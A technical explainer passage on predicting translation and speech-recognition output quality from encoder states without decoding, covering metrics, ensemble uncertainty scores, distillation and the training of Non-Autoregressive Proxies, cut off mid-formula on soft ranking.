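# Predicting a sequence model's output quality from its encodings, without decoding

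## What does it mean to predict an output's quality without producing the output?

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that turns one sequence into another, such as an English sentence into a German one or a recording of speech into a transcript. In many of these models, an encoder turns the input into internal vectors, called encodings, and a decoder then produces the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Predicting quality without decoding means using only the encodings to estimate how good the output would be. A model called a quality predictor makes this estimate and returns it as a single number.

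Predicting quality without producing the output is useful when someone wants the score more than the text. A company may want to discard recordings that its speech recogniser would garble, send hard sentences to a larger model, or flag inputs that look unlike the training data. Fathullah, Radmard and colleagues (2024), in *Who Needs Decoders?*, built quality predictors for these purposes and named them Non-Autoregressive Proxies (NAPs). They used two encoder-decoder models: T5, a Google text model that they trained further to translate, and Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Most large language models have no separate encoder, but they also compute internal vectors from a prompt before the first token of the answer, so one can ask whether those vectors predict output quality too.

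### From input to encodings to output

When an encoder-decoder model translates "The train to the coast leaves at nine" into German, its encoder processes all the tokens together through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information from the other tokens into every token's vector, so the top layer's vector for "leaves" reflects the train's departure much more than the leaves of a tree. The encoder outputs one vector per input token. Whisper's encoder similarly turns a window of up to 30 seconds of audio into a series of vectors in one pass.

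The decoder then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the encodings. If "Der" is the most probable, the decoder adds it to its own input and runs again, which gives "Zug". It continues through "zur Küste fährt um neun Uhr ab" until it produces a marker that ends the output. This is called autoregressive decoding because each token depends on the tokens before it. For example, once the decoder has produced "fährt", the sentence needs the detached prefix "ab" at the end, whereas another verb would have needed a different ending.

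The probability of a whole output y with m tokens, given the input x, is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₘ | y₁ … yₘ₋₁, x)

Ideally the model would return the output with the highest product of token probabilities. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, and *Syntactically Supervised Transformers for Faster Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes the exact search as intractable. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps the B best partial outputs and extends all of them. Suppose "Der" has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has 0.3, while "Es" has 0.4 and a continuation with 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses "Der" and gets a product of 0.18, while a beam of two also keeps "Es" and finds the output with a product of 0.36. Fathullah and colleagues used a beam of 12 for T5 and greedy decoding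 for Whisper.

Training avoids the step-by-step loop. Each training example comes with a reference, the correct output written by a person. In a method called teacher forcing, the decoder receives the reference's earlier tokens as context, regardless of what it would have produced itself. Because the whole reference is available from the start, the model can compute the probabilities at all positions in parallel, as *Lossless Acceleration for Seq2seq Generation with Aggressive Decoding* (2022) explains. After training, there is no reference, so the model needs m sequential steps to produce an output of m tokens.

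Decoding steps take most of the time, although each involves little arithmetic. *Draft & Verify* (2023) explains that memory speed limits decoding speed because the chip has to read all the model's weights again for every new token. In *Fast Transformer Decoding*, Shazeer (2019) timed a six-layer translation model on a batch of 1,024 sequences, with 128 tokens in and 128 out. The encoder took 222 milliseconds for the whole batch. The decoder took 47 milliseconds per step, or about six seconds in all, and beam search with a beam size of four made each output token take more than four times as long. Shazeer cut the step to 3.9 milliseconds by sharing stored attention data across parts of a layer, but the decoder still took more than twice as long as the encoder.

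Decoding also takes most of the time in speech recognition. *Training and Inference Efficiency of Encoder-Decoder Speech Models* (2025) compares an encoder-decoder model that processes 235 seconds of audio per second with a similar model, without such a decoder, that processes 2,728. When Whisper large-v3 runs on a current data-centre chip, the encoder takes only 5–12% as long as greedy decoding, according to *Whisper-Flash* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In their system, a small network proposes eight tokens at once and Whisper checks them in a single pass, which roughly triples the speed without changing the transcripts. A quality predictor that skips decoding therefore saves less time than it would have in 2024, but the saving is still substantial.

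### What the predicted number measures

For speech the usual measure is word error rate (WER). It counts the words that the transcript substitutes (S), deletes (D) or inserts (I) and divides by the number of words N in the reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the reference is "the train to the coast leaves at nine every morning" and the transcript is "the train to coast leaves at five every morning". The transcript has one deletion ("the") and one substitution ("five" for "nine"), so with ten words in the reference, the word error rate (WER) is 2/10, or 20%. The two errors count equally, though only the wrong hour would mislead a passenger. Insertions also count as errors, so the WER can exceed 100%.

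Counting words works badly for translation, where many different wordings are right. BERTScore compares meaning instead. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, run the output and the reference through a language model that gives each token a vector reflecting its context. Every reference token then takes its most similar counterpart in the output, with similarity measured by the angle between the vectors, and the average of these similarities is the recall. Matching in the other direction, from output to reference, gives the precision, and the final score F combines the two:

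F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

"BERTScore: Evaluating Text Generation with BERT" gives an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars". The older metric BLEU, which counts shared runs of words, scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". Contextual vectors can match "foreign" with "imported", so a metric that uses them can credit the paraphrase.

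COMET is a metric that learns from human ratings. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that estimates a score directly. A multilingual encoder turns the source, the output and the reference into one vector each. A small network takes the output and reference vectors, along with products and differences of these vectors, and is trained to predict the score that people gave. Another version works without the reference, and *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) describes it under its usual name, quality estimation. Quality estimation still needs the finished translation, whereas a quality predictor in the sense used here has to work without it.

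These metrics only roughly match human judgment. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), from the WMT translation conference, measured how often metrics order two translations of the same text as a human rater does, ties included. On deliberately difficult texts, BERTScore averaged 0.553, the 2022 version of COMET 0.539, and the best metric 0.558. A predictor that forecast BERTScore perfectly would disagree with human raters as often as BERTScore does.

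### Unusual inputs and failing inputs

People use quality predictors for two tasks. One is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means detecting inputs that come from a different source or domain than the training data, and the other is failure prediction, which means predicting when the output for a particular input will be poor, whether or not the input is unusual.

An OOD detector and a failure predictor can give opposite results for the same input. Imagine a translation model trained on transcribed talks. "The patient takes one tablet each morning" comes from a medical leaflet, which is outside the model's training domain, but the sentence is short, literal and easy to translate. "That project cost me an arm and a leg" could come from any talk, but a word-for-word German translation would describe losing limbs instead of paying a high price. An OOD detector should flag the leaflet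 sentence but not the idiom, and a failure predictor should do the reverse.

The data of Fathullah and colleagues include a case similar to the leaflet. Their largest T5, trained further on talks, had a BERTScore of 68.6 (out of 100) on its own test talks and 70.7 and 70.3 on two sets of medical text. Average scores on different texts are not strictly comparable, since some texts are easier, but these scores don't suggest that the model did worse on medical text. A detector that flagged all the medical text would have correctly identified the change of domain but been little use for warning of bad translations.

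The same confusion appeared earlier in research on image classifiers. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues observe that most papers on OOD detection say they aim to catch a classifier's errors, but test their methods against a label that marks outliers whether or not the classifier got them right. For example, a classifier that separates apes from bears may correctly answer "ape" for a breed of ape missing from its training data. The usual test counts it as a success when a method rejects that image, and also when it keeps an image of a familiar bear that the classifier mistook for an ape. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports that methods that had detected OOD inputs better in earlier work did not reliably catch more errors on familiar inputs.

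A classifier fails when it gives a wrong answer. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) defines the ideal score as one that ranks every wrong answer below every right one. Translations and transcripts vary in quality by degrees, so predicting failure for them means ranking them by quality, and the natural way to judge the predictions is by their correlation with actual quality.

### Correlation and AUROC

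A correlation coefficient compares two lists of numbers, here the predicted and actual qualities of the same outputs. It ranges from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation of the kind it measures) to 1 (full agreement). Three versions are common.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs lie on a straight line. For predictions aᵢ and actual scores bᵢ, with means ā and b̄, it is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

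Its square is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, so a Pearson correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained. Spearman correlation ignores the sizes and compares ranks. With dᵢ the difference between the two ranks of item i among n items, and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall correlation is the number of item pairs that the two lists order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs.

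Suppose four translations have actual scores of 90, 80, 70 and 20, and a predictor gives them 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1, swapping the order of the middle two. Spearman correlation is 0.8, and Kendall correlation is 0.67 because five pairs are in the right order and one is in the wrong order. Pearson correlation is 0.97, because the worst translation lies far from the rest and the predictor placed it correctly. Lavie and colleagues warn about this sensitivity to outliers, but the rank measures, Spearman and Kendall, ignore how large the differences are. Rank measures also have trouble with ties. Whisper made no errors on about half of the recordings used to train its predictor, so those recordings can't be ranked against each other. Fathullah and colleagues therefore used Spearman correlation for translation and Pearson for speech.

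OOD detection has two classes, familiar and unfamiliar, and its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. If two OOD inputs score 0.9 and 0.6 and three familiar ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the OOD input has the higher score in five of the six pairings, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a value below 50% means that familiar inputs tend to get higher warning scores than OOD ones. The same calculation works for failures if one first sets a threshold between good and bad outputs, but it then measures how well the score detects bad outputs rather than unfamiliar inputs.

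### What limits prediction in principle

With greedy or beam search and fixed weights, the full set of encodings determines the output and its token probabilities, because the decoder has no other access to the input. The difficulty is computing a quality score from the encodings with less computation than decoding. A computer program and its input also determine the program's result, but often the quickest way to learn that result is to run the program. Building a quality predictor is a bet that quality can be computed more quickly than by decoding, even if the exact wording cannot.

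*Whisper-Flash* provides some evidence of how much a shallow network can extract from encodings. Its small drafting network has two layers and proposes eight tokens in one pass. When Zhou and colleagues removed its access to the decoder's earlier states, leaving only the encoded audio and the latest token, Whisper still accepted 30% of its proposals, and a proposal counted only if every earlier one in its block was right. Speech is a favourable case because the recording already contains the words to come. Translation allows more choice of wording, so its output is probably harder to predict from the encodings.

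Most quality scores also depend on something outside the model. WER and BERTScore need a reference, and the input does not determine which reference somebody wrote. One source sentence can have many equally good translations, which *Uncertainty in Natural Language Processing* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists among the sources of uncertainty in language tasks. If the translator had chosen another wording, the same output would have received a different BERTScore. At best, a predictor can forecast the average score over the references that people might plausibly have written, but not how far the actual score will deviate from that average.

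Transcripts leave less freedom, but people still transcribe the same audio differently. In *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026), two people who transcribed the same American radio clips differed by a WER of 2.57%, half of the 5.14% between the automatic system and the human reference. References can also be wrong, which makes a correct transcript score worse. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) describes VoxPopuli, a widely used collection of parliamentary speech, as rife with such errors.

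A human judge can replace the reference, but judges can disagree about quality. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared three independent rounds of expert error marking on the same translations. Agreement on the resulting scores was well below 0.667, the customary minimum for even tentative conclusions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators hardly agreed on which passages were free of errors. The passages were long, which leaves more to disagree about, but a predictor trained on one annotator's scores would still learn that person's habits along with the quality of the translation.

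The predictor itself loses further information. The encoder produces one vector per input token, but a small network needs an input of fixed size, so the predictor first pools the vectors into one, most simply by averaging them. Two different sets of encodings can have the same average and lead to different outputs, so the argument from determinism, which holds for the full set, fails for the pooled vector. In a forty-word sentence, a name that could be mistranslated contributes only a fortieth of the average. Whisper pads every clip to 30 seconds, so the average for a short clip consists largely of padding. Attention pooling, a weighted average with learned weights, can discount the padding. For the medium-sized predictor of Fathullah and colleagues, it raised the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual WER on clean read speech from 0.36 to 0.50. The frozen encoder was the same,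 so the gain came from information in the encodings that the plain average had missed.

Everything so far assumes deterministic decoding. Many systems instead sample each token at random according to its probability, with a setting called temperature that controls how far the draws stray from the most probable choice. The encodings then determine a distribution over outputs, not a single output. Zhou and colleagues ran Whisper three times on each of 256 clips, and its WER was 2.24% at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) and 5.57% at temperature 1, with the same encodings. Before sampling begins, a predictor can only estimate the expected quality, averaged over all the outputs the model might produce. Even an exact estimate of that average can be far from the quality of the one transcript the user gets.

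## How do ensembles and predictive uncertainty judge an output?

Most methods for judging an output without a reference generate the output first. The model gives each token a probability as it decodes, and predictive uncertainty is a score computed from these probabilities. Some of these scores need only one model, while others need a deep ensemble, which is several copies of a model trained from different random starts. Ensemble scores treat disagreement between the copies as a sign that the output may be poor. These scores are baselines for a quality predictor, and some predictors are trained to approximate them.

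### Confidence, entropy and mutual information

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, worked out how to compute such scores for whole sequences. Their ensemble of K models produces a single output. At every step it averages the members' probabilities for the next token, and all members continue from the same chosen token. If p̄ stands for the averaged probability, the confidence in an output y of m tokens is

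confidence = (1/m) ln p̄(y | x) = (1/m) Σₜ ln p̄(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

With one model, p̄ is that model's probability. Each further token multiplies the total probability by a number below 1, so without the division by m, long outputs would tend to look worse than short ones.

Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over all possible outputs:

H = −Σ p̄(y | x) ln p̄(y | x), summed over every possible y

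There are far too many possible outputs to compute this sum directly, but the chain rule of entropy splits the entropy of a sequence into the entropies of its steps, so one can average the step entropies along an output that the ensemble has decoded anyway:

H ≈ (1/m) Σₜ Hₜ, where Hₜ = −Σᵥ p̄(v | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) ln p̄(v | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Here v runs over the vocabulary. If beam search has produced several outputs, each counts in proportion to its probability.

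Confidence depends only on the probabilities of the tokens in the output, whereas entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the alternatives. Suppose the chosen token has probability 0.6. If a single alternative has the other 0.4, the entropy is 0.67 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If 400 alternatives have 0.001 each, the entropy is 3.07 nats. The log-probability of the chosen token is −0.51 in both cases.

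Entropy can be high because a sentence has several good translations, or because the models never learned to handle sentences like it. Malinin and Gales call the first data uncertainty and the second knowledge uncertainty. Mutual information estimates knowledge uncertainty by taking the entropy of the averaged probabilities and subtracting the average entropy of the individual members. At step t it is

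Iₜ = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ)

and the score for an output is the average of Iₜ over its tokens.

In an ensemble with two members and a vocabulary of two tokens, if one member gives the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693 nats. Each member has an entropy of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both members give (0.5, 0.5), the total entropy is again 0.693, but so is the entropy of each member, and the mutual information is zero. Confidence can't distinguish the two cases either, because the chosen token has an average probability of 0.5 in both.

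For whole sequences, averaging Iₜ is only a shortcut. The exact definition requires every member to decode its own outputs, and the shortcut doesn't approach the exact value however many shared outputs one samples. Malinin and Gales therefore introduced reverse mutual information, which compares the ensemble's probability for an output with each member's probability for the same output:

R = (1/K) Σₖ (1/m) ln [p̄(y | x) / pₖ(y | x)]

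The score is the average of R over the ensemble's outputs. It needs no extra decoding and becomes exact with enough samples. In the example it is 0.511 nats when the members disagree and zero when they agree.

### Ten translation models and six speech models

Malinin and Gales trained ten models to translate English into German on 4.5 million sentence pairs, and another ten to translate English into French on 40.8 million. For speech, they trained six encoder-decoder models on LibriSpeech, 960 hours of people reading books aloud. Within each group, the models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Combining the models in each group improved the outputs, raising BLEU for German from 28.8 to 30.1 and lowering WER on clean recordings from 5.6% to 4.2%. Four to six translation models, or two or three speech models, would have given most of the gain.

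To test error detection, Malinin and Gales ranked the outputs from most to least uncertain and replaced them with the references in that order. The better the score, the faster the average error falls. They summarised this as a prediction rejection ratio, which is 100% for a perfect ranking and 0% for a random one. On English–German news, confidence reached 45.8%, entropy 28.1% and mutual information 27.3%. On clean LibriSpeech recordings, the figures were 65.9%, 61.2% and 59.0%. Confidence was the best score on all five test sets. Entropy includes the probabilities of tokens that the ensemble did not choose, which are weak evidence of whether the chosen ones are right. This weakens entropy more in translation, where many of those tokens would also have been acceptable. Dividing by length raised the ratio for confidence from 26.6% to 66.8% on recordings of meetings.

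The lower figures for translation may reflect how quality was measured rather than errors that are harder to detect. Malinin and Gales used BLEU, which gives low scores to good paraphrases, so an uncertainty score did worse in their evaluation when it correctly rated those paraphrases as reliable.

Malinin and Gales also measured how well each score detects OOD inputs. The familiar inputs were clean LibriSpeech recordings for speech and English news sentences, given to the English–German ensemble, for translation. The table shows the AUROC in percent, using all the outputs in the beam.

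| OOD inputs | Confidence | Entropy | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech: noisier audiobook recordings | 76.3 | 76.9 | 76.6 | 76.1 |
| Speech: meetings | 97.9 | 96.5 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| Speech: French | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Translation: audiobook transcripts | 74.1 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| Translation: English with shuffled tokens | 82.7 | 82.9 | 96.7 | 96.5 |
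| Translation: French | 21.7 | 27.1 | 65.2 | 79.6 |
| Translation: German | 34.9 | 40.8 | 76.1 | 89.2 |

For speech, the choice of score hardly matters, and detection gets easier as the recordings differ more from clean audiobooks. Malinin and Gales expected speech to be easier than translation because audio also carries information about the speaker, background noise and language, while a translation model receives only tokens.

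The choice matters a lot in translation. When the English–German ensemble received French or German sentences, confidence and entropy did worse than guessing at detecting them. Malinin and Gales looked at the outputs and found that the ensemble was copying the input token by token with high confidence. They confirmed the cause by choosing the decoder's output. With German input and the correct English sentence as the output, entropy detected the foreign input with an AUROC of 98.3%. When the output was instead the same German sentence, which forces the copying, AUROC fell to 22.4%.

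Copying distorts mutual information less, but can still make it fail. The English–French ensemble copied German sentences with such high confidence that mutual information reached only 38.9%, and reverse mutual information 67.8%. The best score depends on the task. Confidence ranks translations of ordinary news by quality better than the disagreement measures do, but it fails badly at detecting input in the wrong language.

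### Disagreement between sampled translations

Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020), in *Wat zei je?*, obtained something like an ensemble from one model by using dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, and engineers normally disable it after training. Xiao and colleagues left it on, so that every run used a slightly different network. They had the model translate each sentence ten times and compared the translations with each other using BLEU, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Their score, BLEUVar, is the average over all pairs of translations of

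(1 − BLEU(yᵢ, yⱼ))²

BLEUVar is 0.01 if every pair has a BLEU of 0.9, and 0.64 if every pair has 0.2. The method returns the translation that agrees best with the others. Unlike the scores above, BLEUVar is computed only from the finished texts, without token probabilities.

For the main test, Xiao and colleagues trained a German–English model on 4.6 million sentence pairs and gave it 3,000 German sentences mixed with 3,000 Dutch ones. Dutch shares much of its vocabulary with German, so the input looks plausible, but the translations were mostly meaningless. For one sentence about debtor countries, the model produced several different translations full of repeated fragments such as "rivalrivalrival". The researchers grouped the outputs by length and multiplied the BLEUVar scores by 10,000. The group averages ran from about 1,500 to 2,800 for German and about 4,800 to 7,000 for Dutch. BLEUVar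 separated the languages into clear clusters, but the model's own sequence probabilities did not.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that Dutch is an extreme case. When an English–German model was trained on the full training set and tested on familiar text, ordinary beam-search confidence ranked translations as well as the dropout scores did, or slightly better. Dropout helped when training data were scarce. It also helped with a milder change of domain, when a model trained on 284,000 sentence pairs of news commentary translated European Parliament speeches.

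Malinin and Gales tried the same comparison of finished texts with their deep ensemble. For French sentences given to the English–German models, its AUROC was 46.8%, slightly worse than guessing. The copying probably explains this, since the outputs agree perfectly if every member copies the French sentence. By contrast, the German–English model produced different nonsense each time it was given Dutch input. Comparing texts therefore detects an unfamiliar input only if the model fails in varied ways. It also takes a lot of compute, since ten translations require ten beam searches.

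### Results with newer models

The models in these experiments were small by current standards. Recent studies of translation and speech models mostly use a single model's probabilities, or substitutes that take less compute than an ensemble.

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, trained one English–French model and tested whether its uncertainty could detect text from eight other sources. Perplexity, which rises as the model's confidence falls, had an average AUROC of 72.3%, and entropy had 69.1%. That is about as good as the simplest measure of distance from the training data. Perplexity's AUROC varied widely between sources and was 91.3% on text about information technology but only 45.1% on legal text. In summarisation, perplexity averaged 63.8% and distance did much better. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to how far the input constrains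 the output. An article has many valid summaries, so a low token probability is weaker evidence of an unfamiliar input than it is in translation.

In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025), Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues scored single tokens in translations from three multilingual models and compared the scores with the places where people had corrected or marked errors. They used average precision, which for a random score equals the share of tokens with errors. For NLLB, a translation model with 3.3 billion parameters, average precision was 0.17 for random scoring, 0.23 for the token's log-probability, and 0.26 for the variance of that log-probability over ten dropout runs. XCOMET, a large trained error detector, reached 0.33 when they used its probabilities instead of its yes-or-no labels. The dropout variance was therefore the best score that needed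 no training on human error labels, though its lead was small. They could not use it on the largest model, Aya, a language model with 35 billion parameters, because its layers contain no dropout.

In speech recognition, disagreement between transcripts, used as a substitute for an ensemble, did not clearly detect errors better than token probabilities. *Pisets* (Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) compared the token probabilities of Whisper large-v3 with two kinds of disagreement: between Whisper and a second recogniser, and between Whisper's transcripts of the original audio and of a stretched copy. Neither kind consistently detected more wrong words for the same number of flags. Flagging about 5% of the words caught 35% of the errors, excluding words that Whisper left out, which a score attached to output words cannot flag. The test covered only seven Russian lecture recordings,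 so a modest advantage for disagreement could have gone unnoticed.

Agreement between models can be a strict filter, but it discards many outputs. *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech* (2026) describes a test on Dutch children reading prompts aloud. A version of Whisper adapted to such speech had a WER of 5.1%. Keeping only the transcripts that matched the prompt lowered the WER to 0.5% and left 42.1% of the recordings. Also requiring the original Whisper to produce the same text lowered it to 0.3%, but left only 26.6%. Most of the improvement came from matching against the prompt, which isn't available for free speech.

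*Read What You Hear* (2026) repeats a common complaint that a recogniser's own probabilities take little compute but are often too high. This overconfidence matters if someone wants to read 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right, but it matters less for ranking, because AUROC and the prediction rejection ratio depend only on the order of the scores. It harms the ranking when it affects some inputs more than others, as it did with the copied sentences.

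### Distilling an ensemble into one model

An ensemble of five needs about five times the memory and computation of one model. Distillation reduces this by training one model, the student, to imitate the ensemble. In ordinary distillation, the student learns the averaged probabilities, which loses the information about how much the members disagree. In the two-member example, the student would learn (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so its output would not distinguish them.

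Ensemble distribution distillation also teaches the student how much the members' predictions vary. Earlier work had the student predict a distribution over sets of token probabilities, but training became difficult with large vocabularies. Fathullah, Xia and Gales (2023), in *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties*, used logits instead, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For every token in the vocabulary, their student predicts the centre μ and the spread σ of a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. If z is a member's logit, training minimises the average over members and tokens of

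|z − μ| / σ + ln σ

The first term penalises a centre far from the members' logits, and the second penalises an unnecessarily wide spread. After training, one can draw sets of logits from these distributions, convert them into probabilities and use them like ensemble members in the formulas for entropy and mutual information.

The student had 78 million parameters, compared with 305 million for five separate models, and translated about as well as they did. It also detected OOD inputs better. With mutual information as the score, its AUROC was 73.1% on medical text, compared with 61.9% for a deep ensemble of five, and 66.8% on Reddit comments, compared with 63.7%. On Wikipedia articles about Kyoto, both were below 50%, with the student at 48.8% and the ensemble at 44.0%. Fathullah, Xia and Gales attribute part of the ensemble's weaker detection to length. The ensemble became more confident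 as its outputs grew longer, so unfamiliar texts with long sentences received low uncertainty scores. The student's entropy hardly depended on length. Fitting Laplace distributions directly to the ensemble's logits raised its AUROC on medical text to 72.1% but lowered it on Reddit comments to 56.1%, so the choice of distribution explains only part of the student's advantage.

The student still has to decode. Its μ and σ at each step depend on the previous tokens, so it cannot compute the mutual information of the tenth token until it has produced the first nine. Distillation reduces the computation per step but not the number of steps. Someone who needed only the score could stop after a few tokens, and Malinin and Gales observe that uncertainty depends more on the input early in a sequence and more on the preceding output later. But this score would miss any problems later in the sentence.

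## How is a predictor trained to read a quality score from encodings?

Fathullah and colleagues trained their NAPs in two steps. They first used the main model, including its decoder, and a reference to compute a score for every training input. Then they trained a small network to predict those scores from the encodings alone. The trained network needs neither the decoder nor a reference. Distillation keeps the decoding loop because the student is trained to match the ensemble token by token, rather than only the final score for the whole output.

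### From many vectors to one number

By default, the NAP uses a copy of the main model's encoder and keeps its weights fixed. For an input of L tokens, the encoder produces L vectors, v₁ to v_L, and a pooling layer combines them into one vector v. Average pooling gives every position the weight 1/L. Attention pooling compares each position with a learned vector q, called the query, and turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1:

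aₗ = exp(q · Kvₗ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · Kvⱼ / √d)

v = Σₗ aₗ Vvₗ

K and V are learned matrices and d is the length of q. The NAP uses multi-head attention, which does this several times in parallel on different parts of the vectors and combines the results. If an input has four positions with scaled similarities of 3, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.87 and the others get 0.04 each, whereas average pooling would give all four a weight of 0.25.

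The pooled vector goes through a network with three layers, called the head:

v → linear → softmax → linear → tanh → linear → score

A linear layer multiplies its input by a learned matrix and adds learned constants. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, like probabilities, and tanh squeezes each number to between −1 and 1. Fathullah and colleagues chose this order of layers after a toy experiment in which a two-layer network with tanh learned to compute entropy from a list of probabilities. Encodings are not probabilities, so Fathullah and colleagues put another linear layer and a softmax in front to produce what they call "virtual" probabilities. These don't correspond to actual tokens, but they give the later layers the kind of input normally used to compute an uncertainty score.

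For the largest T5, the encoder has 335 million parameters and the head has 20.9 million, which is consistent with hidden layers of 4,096 units. Only the head changes during training, which saves time and memory and allows several heads to share one encoder pass. For example, one head can predict confidence and another BERTScore. Fathullah and colleagues expected that training the encoder as well could improve the predictions without slowing them down, but they left it fixed because they wanted to show that the approach works, not to build the best possible predictor. The encoder can also come from a smaller version of the main model or from a different model.

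### Uncertainty or measured quality as the target

One way to train the predictor is to have it estimate the main model's uncertainty about the reference. For "The train to the coast leaves at nine", the decoder receives the human German translation, and the model's confidence in that translation becomes the training target for the English sentence. Entropy can be used as a target in the same way. To obtain mutual information targets, Fathullah and colleagues gave the reference to an ensemble of three T5 models.

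Like teacher forcing, this set-up avoids step-by-step decoding, but it needs inputs with references. It also avoids exposure bias, which arises because the decoder sees correct earlier tokens in training but its own, sometimes mistaken, tokens in use. Uncertainty computed along the model's own output can be misleadingly low after a mistake. In an experiment by Malinin and Gales, for example, an ensemble confidently copied German sentences. However, the target describes a translation the user will never see, and a model may give the reference a low probability simply because it gives another good wording a higher one.

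In the other set-up, the predictor learns to predict the measured quality of the main model's own output. The main model decodes every training input, and a metric scores each output against its reference. Fathullah and colleagues used BERTScore for translation and word error rate for speech. They also trained predictors on the number of wrong words instead of the rate. These targets are closer to what a user wants to know, but they require references and a full decoding of the training data.

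Decoding the training data is slow, but it only has to be done once. T5 Large took 827 seconds to translate 8,079 test sentences with a beam size of 12. At that rate, the 206,112 training sentences would take almost six hours on one chip. Whisper's largest version decoded speech in about a tenth of the recording's duration, so the 960 hours of training audio in LibriSpeech would take roughly 99 hours.

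When only unlabelled data is available, Fathullah and colleagues suggest decoding the inputs and training the predictor on the model's uncertainty about its own outputs, although this brings back exposure bias.

The predictor learned a substantial part of the reference-based uncertainty scores. On test talks, the Spearman correlation between the largest NAP's output and its target was 0.63 for entropy, 0.56 for mutual information and 0.42 for confidence. A distilled T5 of the same size had a higher correlation for entropy (0.75) but a much lower one for confidence (0.21).

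Earlier predictors of WER mostly used the transcript as well as the audio. In *Fast Word Error Rate Estimation Using Self-Supervised Representations for Speech and Text*, Park, Lu and colleagues (2023) separately averaged the vectors computed from the recording and those computed from the transcript, and gave both averages to a small network. Their estimator can therefore run only after the recogniser has finished. *Automatic Speech Recognition System-Independent Word Error Rate Estimation* (2024) avoids decoding the training data for such an estimator by generating erroneous transcripts from the references, so the estimator isn't tied to a particular recogniser. This method doesn't work for a NAP, because a NAP takes no transcript as input and must learn which recordings its own recogniser gets wrong.

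The choice between uncertainty and quality as a target also matters for language models. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained small linear classifiers on a language model's internal vectors. For each question, they sampled ten answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy of the groups' shares. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers have the same meaning and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings. Classifiers trained to detect high entropy needed no correct answers for training, and they detected wrong answers on new tasks better than classifiers trained on whether answers were right. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to find in the vectors because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. The same could hold for translation, but translation differs enough from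 short-answer question answering that it needs its own test.

### Training on order

Each target is a single number, so the obvious way to train the predictor is to penalise the difference between its output and the target. WER estimators usually use the mean squared error for this, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition System-Independent Word Error Rate Estimation*. Fathullah and colleagues instead penalised the predictor for ranking inputs in the wrong order. Ranking is easier than predicting the scores themselves, and it is enough for OOD detection, where only the order of the inputs matters.

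Training uses one batch of inputs at a time. The Spearman loss is L = −ρ, where ρ is the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the targets in the batch, so minimising the loss maximises the correlation. For example, if four inputs have targets 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60 and predictions 1.0, 2.4, 2.1 and 3.0, the predictions swap the two middle items, so the correlation is 0.8 and the loss is −0.8. The predictions are on a different scale from the targets, but this does not affect the loss.

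A network learns from the gradient, which is how much the loss changes when an output changes slightly. A loss computed from exact ranks provides no useful gradient, because it changes only when the order of the predictions changes. If the third prediction rises from 2.1 to 2.3, the order and the loss stay the same. At 2.5, the order becomes correct and the loss drops to −1. The gradient is zero everywhere except at these jumps, where it is undefined.

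Fathullah and colleagues solved this with an existing method that replaces exact ranks with soft ranks, which change gradually. The method treats each possible ranking of the batch as a point. For four items there are 24 such points, and they form the corners of a solid shape. The method divides the predictions by a smoothing constant ε and finds the closest point inside the shape or on its surface. For two predictions a < b, the soft rank of b is

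1.5 + (b − a) / (2ε), but at most 2

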